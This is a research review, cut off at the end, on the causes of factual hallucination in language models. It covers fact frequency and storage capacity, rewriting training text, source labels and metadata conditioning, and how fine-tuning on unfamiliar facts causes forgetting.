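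Some researchers argue that a model's structure causes hallucination and that flawed data only amplify it. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested part of this claim with two families of models trained on the same data. Pythia models use attention, the standard mechanism, to combine information across a text, while Mamba models use a different mechanism. Each prompt contained a false statement and a question about the same fact. At 2.8 billion parameters, the Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and the Mamba model in 566.

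So architecture affects how often a flaw in the prompt reaches the answer. But Sadi and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, so their experiment can't show how much false training text amplifies hallucination. They also examined 111 answers in which a chat model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they asked for each fact by itself, the models got only 2 right, so most of the first errors came from missing knowledge rather than from the surrounding text.

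### How frequency and capacity limit recall

Models are most likely to lack facts that rarely appear in their pretraining text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall rises with both model size and topic frequency, and that larger models can recall rarer topics. The study only observes existing models, so it can't prove that frequency causes better recall. Proving that would require pretraining models while varying frequency independently of model size. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compares models trained on the same corpus. Most perform similarly on frequent facts, but the models differ notably on rare ones.

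A model can also store only a limited amount of information. One common estimate, from experiments with controlled sets of facts, is two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the estimated content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) suggests that capacity may be substantially higher, because earlier experimenters trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little.

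A made-up example shows why too many facts can be a problem. Suppose a model can store 5 million bits, and its corpus contains a million unrelated facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers. Each answer takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the model has room for half of the facts. If it stores that half, it can answer 500,000 questions correctly. If it instead stores five bits about every fact, it can narrow each answer to 32 candidates, and guessing among them gives only about 31,000 correct answers.

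The model is missing 5 million bits in both cases, so the pretraining loss is the same, and the training objective doesn't favor learning some facts properly and ignoring the rest. Regularities ease the problem. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) explains that if a known rule lets the model derive several facts from one, it only has to store that one.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) use information theory to analyse this limit in *Cram Less to Fit More*. They show that accuracy falls below what a model's capacity allows whenever the facts in its training data contain more information than it can hold. The shortfall is worse if a few facts are very common and most are rare. To reduce the shortfall, they use only the training loss to identify facts that take up space without being learnable, then remove them and give more emphasis to rarer facts that the model can learn.

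Pruning raised accuracy to the capacity limit on partly artificial data. Ye and colleagues also pretrained GPT2-Small (110 million parameters) on Wikipedia text. With pruning, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset. However, the model gets no chance to learn the pruned facts. Training loss also doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so the method could keep a falsehood that is easy to learn.

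A larger model may not need pruning. When Wang and colleagues kept only half of their extracted facts and used more practice questions for each, the PopQA score fell from 27.0% to 24.8%. Their model was more than 60 times the size of GPT2-Small, so it may well have had room for all the facts.

In the largest models, storage may not be the main limit on factual accuracy. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original text preceding it, and as known if the model could also correctly answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first.

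These models were only slightly less likely to encode rare facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training, though, so models may store facts from obscure web pages less reliably.

### Restating facts so that models can recall them

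The wording of the training text affects whether a model can use what it has stored. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) pretrained models on biographies of invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could recite it but usually failed to answer questions about it. They answered most questions correctly when the corpus restated each biography in several wordings and sentence orders, even though the restatements added no new facts. With varied text, the models linked each detail to the person's name instead of to the words that came before it.

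In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to real documents. A model reads a document, proposes ways to study it, such as a timeline, a quiz or an analogy, and writes new training text using each one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions, with about 4 billion words of generated text for each rewriting method.

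| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

For the score in the last row, the researchers told the model what kind of test to prepare for. Without that hint, Active Reading still reached 63.3%, compared with 65.9% for the untrained model with the right article in its prompt. Active Reading covered no more of the answers than the other methods did, and slightly fewer than generated questions. Lin and colleagues think the variety of the text made the difference, since the more effective methods generally produced less repetitive text.

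Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, also found that plain paraphrasing soon stops helping. Yang's alternative, EntiGraph, uses GPT-4 to describe how the people, places and ideas in a document relate to one another. EntiGraph expanded 1.3 million tokens of source text to 455 million, and accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. Training on this text gave the model 80% of the improvement it would have gained from being able to consult the documents.

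Recall gets harder as the number of documents grows. When Lin and colleagues trained on 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, still less than 2% of the encyclopedia, the model's score on the original questions fell substantially. They restored the score by raising the learning rate (the size of each training update) 30-fold and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then generated a trillion tokens of Active Reading text from 6 million Wikipedia articles and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, on it alongside ordinary text.

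WikiExpert scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from and 17.1% for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, which covers more commonly known facts, it gained only about two points, from 29.0% to 31.2%, while the larger Llama scored 41.5%. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' method beat WRAP by almost six points on PopQA subjects with fewer than 1,000 page views a month, but by only about one point on the most popular subjects. Restating text seems to help most with rare facts, though WikiExpert still did not correctly answer about three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions.

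### Factual errors in synthetic text

A model that writes training text can also add errors to it. The risk is greater when it writes new documents than when it paraphrases, because it must add content that isn't in the source. Yang studied one such method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which a model learns how documents in its corpus relate to each other and then writes new ones, without help from a stronger model. In samples of 10,000 documents per source, the synthetic text contained more factual errors than the real text. The gap narrowed with more real seed data, perhaps because a model trained on more real text makes up less. EntiGraph instead limits invention by giving the writing model the source documents.

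Restating a fact many times also repeats any mistake in it. If a rewriting model misreads a date and repeats the wrong date in ten documents, the error becomes frequent and consistent, and Krestnikov's models showed little resistance to such errors. Wang and colleagues therefore check facts before generating text from them. Their main tests, like those for Active Reading, count correct answers to short questions, so these tests could miss an increase in false statements when a model writes freely.

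## What does labelling training text by source or quality achieve?

A developer can put a label in front of doubtful text, such as its source website or a good or bad quality rating, instead of filtering the text out or rewriting it. Models readily learn to follow these labels, which can also help them store facts. There is much less evidence that labelled training makes a model more truthful when the prompt has no label.

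### How a label changes what a model learns

Labelling lets a model learn a separate distribution for each kind of text. The model is still trained to predict each next token, but the label comes before the text. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages about one medical question, 400 from medical sites and 600 from gossip sites, and that 95% of the medical passages and 20% of the gossip passages are correct. Without labels, a model that learns these frequencies answers correctly half the time, because 380 + 120 = 500 of the passages are correct. With labels, it answers correctly 95% of the time after the medical label and 20% of the time after the gossip label. To get the more accurate answers, the user or their software puts the medical label before every prompt.

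Deleting the gossip pages would also raise the figure to 95%. But the model would lose everything on those pages, including other facts, ordinary language and the myth itself, which it must learn in order to correct. Labelling keeps all of this, but the gossip still uses some of the model's capacity, and anyone who can supply the gossip label can prompt the model for more gossip. The medical sites' own errors also remain, because a source label can't separate true from false claims within a source. If a prompt has no label, the model has to infer from the wording which kind of text should follow.

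### Early experiments with control tokens and page titles

Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared labelling text with deleting it in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence, or each line of code, and a program put a control token in front of it to mark it as good or bad. To generate text, the researchers prompted the trained model with the good token. Labelling these smaller pieces worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, as earlier work had done.

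This method, called conditional training, cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and did about as well as ordinary pretraining on general language tests. Deleting low-scoring documents beat it on only one of the three properties that Korbak and colleagues measured. They call their approach pretraining with human feedback, but this report classes conditional training as a data-level method because the scorer rates existing text and the model only imitates it.

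The three properties were toxicity, leaks of personal information, and compliance with a style guide for Python code. Factual accuracy was not among them, although Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the things people don't want models to imitate. The omission matters because truth is harder to label. A classifier can usually spot an insult or a badly formatted line from the text itself, but checking a date requires outside evidence.

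An earlier experiment did measure factual accuracy in free writing. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia and had it continue prompts. They counted a named entity, such as a person or date, as an error if it didn't appear on the relevant Wikipedia page. They also measured how often a Wikipedia sentence entailed the continuation, which is a stricter test.

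| Continued training | Named-entity errors | Entailed continuations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 10.1% |
| Wikipedia | 42.7% | 7.1% |
| Wikipedia with page titles | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| The same, with loss on only the second half of each sentence | 23.6% | 17.4% |

Training on Wikipedia alone did not help, but putting the page title before every sentence cut named-entity errors by about a third. Lee and colleagues explain that training software often cuts documents into chunks, which can leave a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" with nothing to show who "he" is. The title identifies the subject of the text, whereas a quality label indicates how reliable the text is.

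Adding titles also raised the share of entailed continuations from 7.1% to 8.7%, still below the 10.1% for the model with no continued training. The share passed 10.1% only after a second change, which made training ignore the first half of each sentence and focus on the rest, where factual detail usually comes. With both changes, a 530-billion-parameter model's named-entity errors fell from 33.3% to 18.3% under ordinary sampling. But its writing also became less varied, and correct names missing from the Wikipedia page still counted as errors, so some of the gain may come from safer, more repetitive text.

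### Protecting useful facts from junk

Labels can also affect how much a model stores. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used biographies of invented people, as in their work on restated facts. One-eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, each of which the model saw 100 times. The rest was junk drawn from biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared no more than once.

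The junk cut the amount of useful information that models stored by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction shrank to a factor of two. With 300 exposures to each useful biography, models trained with the label stored as much as models trained without junk for 100 exposures, while models trained with unlabelled junk and biographies stored only a third as much.

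Nothing in the training data explained what the token meant, but the model could learn from the text that people introduced by it would come up again and were worth memorising. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's domain name could play the same role in a real corpus.

The junk in this experiment did damage because it contained an enormous number of facts that no model could learn from a single mention. When the researchers replaced it with many biographies of the same 1,000 people, the harm disappeared. The experiment therefore supports labelling as a way to use a model's limited capacity better. Because the junk was not false, the experiment leaves open whether labels reduce the influence of false claims.

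### Web addresses as labels in real pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used domain names to label ordinary web text. Their method, MeCo, puts each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. The last 10% uses unlabelled text, so that the model also works on prompts without a label. The loss covers only the page's own tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the labels.

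MeCo raised the average score on ten multiple-choice tests for models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. After training on 160 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% with MeCo and 55.7% with ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo did equally well with a third less data. The method also helped on two other web corpora.

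The gains varied a lot between tests. The same model improved by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, but by only 0.2 on MMLU, and it lost 1.6 points on questions about social situations. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration. They estimate that results would vary little between runs, but a one-point average gain is still modest.

They next replaced every domain name with a random string, and the average remained 56.7%, so the model didn't need to recognise that a label referred to Wikipedia or to a gossip site. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%, while bare endings such as "org", which group together very different sites, gave 56.2%. These results suggest that labels help mainly by grouping related documents. Gao and colleagues propose that training may come to favour the groups that contain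 more useful text, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, or that grouping may help the model represent the corpus in a more structured way.

Recognisable labels are still useful for steering a finished model. Gao and colleagues tested the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, without worked examples. It scored 54.7% with no label, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site before each question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses can also help. When the researchers made up a suitable address for each of the ten tests, the MeCo model's average score rose by half a point, while the ordinary model's barely changed.

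### Questions with more than one true answer

Some questions have different correct answers in different places. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and deleting either fact would make a model less useful. Source labels suit this problem well because they can show where each fact applies.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (*MAPLE*, 2026) pretrained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. Some models saw each article's web address, country and continent before the text, and others saw only the article. They then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers differ between two countries, giving the country in a label instead of in the question. A model passed if changing the label moved its preference towards the right answer for both countries.

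Both kinds of model saw labels during this test, so the difference between them comes from training. Labelled training raised the pass rate from 6.04% to 7.78% for models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.36% to 24.13% for models with 3 billion. Tripling the model's size raised the pass rate much more than labelling the corpus did, and the best model still failed on about three-quarters of the questions. The researchers trained each model once, so part of these small gains could come from variation between training runs.

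Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the labels separately by measuring how well models predicted new articles. The web address alone gave most of the benefit, perhaps because it often reveals the country as well as the publisher. But labels could not make up for missing text. When the researchers left one continent's articles out of training, models got worse at predicting articles from that continent, with or without labels.

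### Do models learn more from reliable sources?

A label might also change how a model learns from new text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages. In the first stage, the model read statements linking made-up aliases to famous people, such as one identifying "xyz" as Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Statements that agreed with the answers came after a random string, the reliable tag. For example, the statement that xyz was Cleopatra would get this tag if the answers described xyz as a queen. Statements that conflicted with the answers came after a different random string, the unreliable tag.

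In the second stage, the model read statements about new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other, but saw no questions or answers about them. It later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if the statement had carried the reliable tag. The two groups of statements differed only in their tags, so the first stage must have changed how much the model learned from statements with each tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but repeatable. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

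Contrary to the simple account, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. They could not explain this, but the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one. The first stage may have mostly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag.

Reliability in this experiment also meant agreement with other training text, which is not the same as truth. When 95% of the statements tagged as reliable were correct, the model absorbed the wrong ones more than it absorbed correct statements tagged as unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could make bad sources look reliable in the same way. This concern is realistic because Krestnikov's models showed no preference for correct maths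 over a consistent false rule. However, all the evidence for implicit meta-learning comes from toy datasets, and nobody knows how strong the effect is in ordinary pretraining.

### When a reliable tag points to a wrong answer

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) found that models can come to depend heavily on a tag. They fine-tuned three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on questions from CommonsenseQA. Each correct option had "(Reward: 5)" beside it, and each wrong option had "(Reward: 0)". Every training answer was correct. When the researchers moved the high-reward tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models fine-tuned without tags.

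The nonsense word "Florp" had the same effect, so the word "Reward" was not responsible. Telling two of the models to ignore the tag barely helped, as they still followed it on 97% and 100% of questions. Without the tags, the models answered 72–78% of questions correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

On a set of science questions, a model followed misleading tags about 95% of the time if the tags had always been right during training, but about 5% of the time if they had been right half the time. A tag beside the correct option gives away the answer, whereas a domain name before a web page reveals very little about any particular claim. Pretraining on pages labelled with their web addresses may therefore make a model much less dependent on the labels.

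Jia and Wu also tested conflicting tags, putting "(Correct answer)" beside the right option and the high reward beside a wrong one. In an early run, the model followed the reward tag 78.6% of the time. They withdrew this result because they could not reproduce it, even with the original code, and had no record of the software environment they had used. In the newer runs, one model followed the reward tag only 13.8% of the time, and another followed the correctness tag on 96.9% of questions. Jia and Wu caution that this is not a preference for truth either. The correctness tag supplied the answer, so the models only had to choose which tag to follow.

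### Do ordinary models discount untrustworthy sources?

Most models learn from text without source labels, but they often see web addresses later, when they search the web for a user. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether ordinary chat models take these addresses into account. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and gave each document a matching address. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not rely on facts from training.

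The test has three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document disagree about a number. In the third, the model writes a summary and should leave out claims that appear only in the untrustworthy document. The prompts for all three tell the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. The failure rates below are for tests that use fan fiction as the untrustworthy source and, in the second and third tasks, *Britannica* as the trustworthy one.

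| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 96.7% | 71.3% |
| Choose between conflicting documents | 24.3% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Leave fan fiction out of a summary | 29.5% | 33.5% | 6.7% |

The models could correctly rank the sources when asked, so they had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it, especially when no better document was available. The two models that reason before answering, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were much better at resolving contradictions. But in one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary. These models are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones may well do better.

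Ahdritz and Kleiman think that pretraining on text without source information contributes to these failures. They suggest labelled pretraining as a possible remedy but did not test it. The strong results on contradictions show that models can learn a lot about source quality without labels, so the problem may come as much from post-training, where developers reward models for answering from the documents provided.

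### Following a label, storing facts and preferring the truth

A model may follow labels well and still perform poorly without them. When Gao and colleagues labelled the whole corpus and left out the unlabelled final phase, their model averaged 50.3% on ordinary prompts, more than five points below standard pretraining. Jia and Wu found a larger drop on maths questions. Models trained with a perfectly reliable tag answered only 32–41% correctly without it, while models whose training tags were right half the time answered 81–87% correctly.

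Storing more facts also does not necessarily make a model prefer true ones. A token that helps a model memorise accurate biographies would presumably help it memorise a consistent set of invented ones too, since Allen-Zhu and Li's setup does not depend on whether the useful biographies are true.

TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, provides the most direct evidence on whether training with labels makes a model more truthful when its prompts have none. MeCo raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score from 35.2% to 38.5%. But ordinary pretraining reached 37.8% with 80 billion more tokens, and also when a quality classifier chose the text, so it is unclear whether labels improve truthfulness in a way these other methods don't. The test is also multiple-choice, so it doesn't show whether labels make free writing more truthful. Testing this would require training matched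 models on text with known falsehoods, with and without source labels, and then checking the claims each model makes when its prompts have no labels.

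## Why can correct fine-tuning examples make a model less accurate?

Fine-tuning examples show a base model how to answer, but they may also contain facts it never learned. Training on these unfamiliar facts can make the model worse at questions it used to answer correctly, even if every example is true. Researchers disagree about the cause, which affects whether developers should remove the unfamiliar facts or change how the model trains on them.

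### Known and unknown facts

Several researchers had suspected this effect before Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions based on Wikidata entries. To estimate what the model already knew, they asked it each question ten times, with a different set of worked examples in the prompt each time. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer (produced by always picking the most probable token) and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

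| Category | Model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
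| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on questions about facts not in those sets. The score therefore measures how well the model uses what it learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown examples out made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the unknown examples did clear harm. A simple formula fits the results well:

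accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half of the fine-tuning examples are unknown to the model, it would score about 40.6% after learning only the known half, and its score would fall to 36.4% as it learned the rest.

Accuracy fell most when every training example was unknown to the model. Overall accuracy dropped from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes, and accuracy on highly known facts dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. The model also became less accurate on kinds of questions absent from the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming the founders of companies.

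Models trained only on "maybe known" facts scored 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for those trained only on highly known facts, mainly because they did better on test questions that were also "maybe known". Fine-tuning seems to teach a model to retrieve facts it knows less firmly, but only if the training examples include such facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the questions whose answers the model didn't know, but changing those answers to "I don't know". When these questions made up half of the training set, the change raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.8% on the questions the model answered, and extra training no longer reduced it. But the model answered only 59% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, down from 43%.

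### Why do new facts damage old ones?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compare three explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Fine-tuning may teach a model to respond even when it doesn't know the answer, because every training question comes with an answer. New facts may push out old ones because the model is running out of storage. New facts may instead disturb only the old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

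They first reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on held-out highly known facts peaked at 93% within two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

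To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined parts of real city names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million invented places, the city-like names reduced accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while the identifiers reduced it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

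A shortage of storage would not explain this difference, since a million facts about identifiers also take up space. To test similarity more finely, the researchers created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with random characters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind.

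| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence that similarity drives the forgetting, but weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches models to guess. The model could originally answer all the held-out questions, so the test measures forgetting and doesn't measure whether a model starts inventing answers about things it never knew. Both problems could occur in the same model.

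Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a simple mathematical picture of memory. Each subject has a vector k, each answer has a vector u, and the model gives the answer with the highest score for the subject. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_new is the vector of the new fact's answer, and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. Because Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy if the score for Greece rises above the score for Italy. The model is less likely to forget a fact if the correct answer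 starts with a much higher score than the alternatives.

The account correctly predicts the order of the four kinds of name, but not the size of the effect. It implies that interference grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old one. Given the similarities in the table, a million identifiers should have done more damage than 10,000 city-like names, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

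The loss of accuracy can also spread between tasks with similar wording. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught a small Qwen model about a group of invented people, then fine-tuned it on one attribute, such as university, for people it had never read about. Its accuracy on that attribute for the first group fell by more than half. With reasoning tasks instead, performance fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

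Dang and colleagues also found that the model paid less attention to the person's name as its accuracy fell, and they think this contributes to the errors. The evidence is mixed, and the loss of attention may be more a symptom than a cause. A penalty on changes to the attention layers' outputs restored much of the accuracy on real Wikidata questions, but attention to the names in those questions fell even further. Kaplan and colleagues found that forgetting was just as bad when they froze the attention layers and trained only the rest of the network.

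The same experiments suggest that ending training with known facts can limit the drop in accuracy. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first, then on known facts, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and clearly better than when they shuffled the same examples together.

### Learning new facts without forgetting old ones

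If interference causes the forgetting, a developer can try to limit it without removing the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, then froze a copy. Training continued on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy's predictions:

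L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of KL(softmax(z_teacher ÷ τ) ‖ softmax(z_student ÷ τ))

L_task is the ordinary next-token loss. The z values are the raw scores that each copy gives to the possible next tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The researchers set the penalty's weight λ to 1 and the temperature τ to 0.5. The low temperature makes the penalty depend mostly on the most probable tokens.

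The student can still learn new facts that the teacher doesn't know, despite the penalty. With these settings, the combined loss for a token is lowest when the student gives the correct token more than half of the probability, which is enough to make it the top choice. Ordinary training would keep pushing the probability towards 100%, which changes the model's outputs far more than necessary.

Self-distillation cut the fall in held-out accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts (within 1.5 percentage points). Methods that limit how much the parameters change worked much less well, leaving held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

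Developers who don't want the model to learn new facts have a simpler option, which is to train only the attention layers. When trained this way, the Qwen model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the held-out facts.

Both methods also helped with ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation, and 0.9 with attention-only training. In comparisons judged by a language model, responses from self-distillation won slightly more often than those from standard SFT, while attention-only training did somewhat worse. The drop from standard SFT was only 2.6 points when measured from the model's starting accuracy instead of its peak.

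Not all forms of self-distillation teach a model new material well. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested a form in which the teacher has the correct answer in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of that answer. Across four models, this method beat standard SFT on new tasks by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points.

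An earlier method has the student model generate its own answers and learn from the teacher's probabilities for them. It left a Llama model worse at the new tasks than before training, probably because the model's early answers were often wrong. But it preserved old abilities better. After training on tool use, one Qwen model's TruthfulQA score stayed at about 58.7% with the earlier method, but fell to 52.8% with Zhu and colleagues' method and 52.2% with standard SFT.

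### Training a model on its own claims

Most of this evidence comes from short answers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman et al., 2025) studied longer ones, using three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. It compared training on correct text with training on text that matches what the model already treats as true, to see which makes the model more factual.

For biographies, the researchers started with a list of about 7,200 people. For each person, they used either the opening of the Wikipedia article, as correct "gold" text, or ten biographies generated by the model. A program split each text into atomic claims, and a filter removed the doubtful ones. The external filter kept claims that the Wikipedia article supported. The internal filter was a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal state as it processes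 the claim. The researchers trained the probe on claims about 250 other people, labeled by the external filter.

Another language model then merged the surviving claims into a new biography. If no claims survived, the researchers used a refusal instead. They kept the number of claims the same across versions of the data so that the length of the training text could not explain differences in the results. They then fine-tuned the model and checked its biographies of new people against Wikipedia. The results below are for Mistral.

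| Training text | Filter | Factual precision | Claims per answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | None | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own | Random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own | Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own text with randomly chosen claims worked about as well as training on correct Wikipedia text. More than half of the gain from 29.6% to 76.6% therefore seems to come from shorter answers and more refusals. The choice of claims accounts for the other 23 points.

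The best model also gave readers less information. Multiplying precision by the number of claims suggests that supported claims per answer fell from an average of about 19 to 8, and unsupported claims from about 44 to between 2 and 3.

For Mistral, fine-tuning on correct text was still better than no fine-tuning, but it sometimes made the other models less accurate. Training on correct plot summaries of books and films lowered Llama 2's precision on new plots from 47.4% to 25.8% and Gemma's from 28.7% to 21.4%. Training the models on their own summaries, filtered by the probe, instead raised precision to 59.2% for Llama 2 and 52.3% for Gemma.

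The probe usually produced more factual models than the external filter, even though the probe selected less accurate text. Newman and colleagues think this text fits the model's knowledge better. The advantage was generally greatest for rarely mentioned subjects. But the claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed, so some of the gain may come from vaguer statements, which are easier to get right.

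The gains largely carried over to other subjects. The table gives Mistral's precision after training on its own text with the probe.

| Trained on | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Biographies | 76.6% | 59.7% | 53.6% |
| Plots | 68.6% | 70.9% | 52.0% |
| Medical terms | 56.8% | 54.1% | 68.8% |

Transfer worked best from biographies to plots. Precision rose by 46 points, while the average number of claims stayed at 10 and the model refused only 2.5% of requests. Other transfers had larger drawbacks. For example, the model trained on plots refused 44.5% of requests for biographies. Llama 2's precision also rose in most cases, but training on medical terms slightly reduced its precision on plots.

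### Removing claims that a model cannot recall

To find the claims that a base model cannot recall, Becker and colleagues use a method called Recall Rewrite, which splits each human-written response into claims. For each factual claim, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The stronger model then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if it meets two conditions:

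- at least two of the five questions get at least one supporting answer
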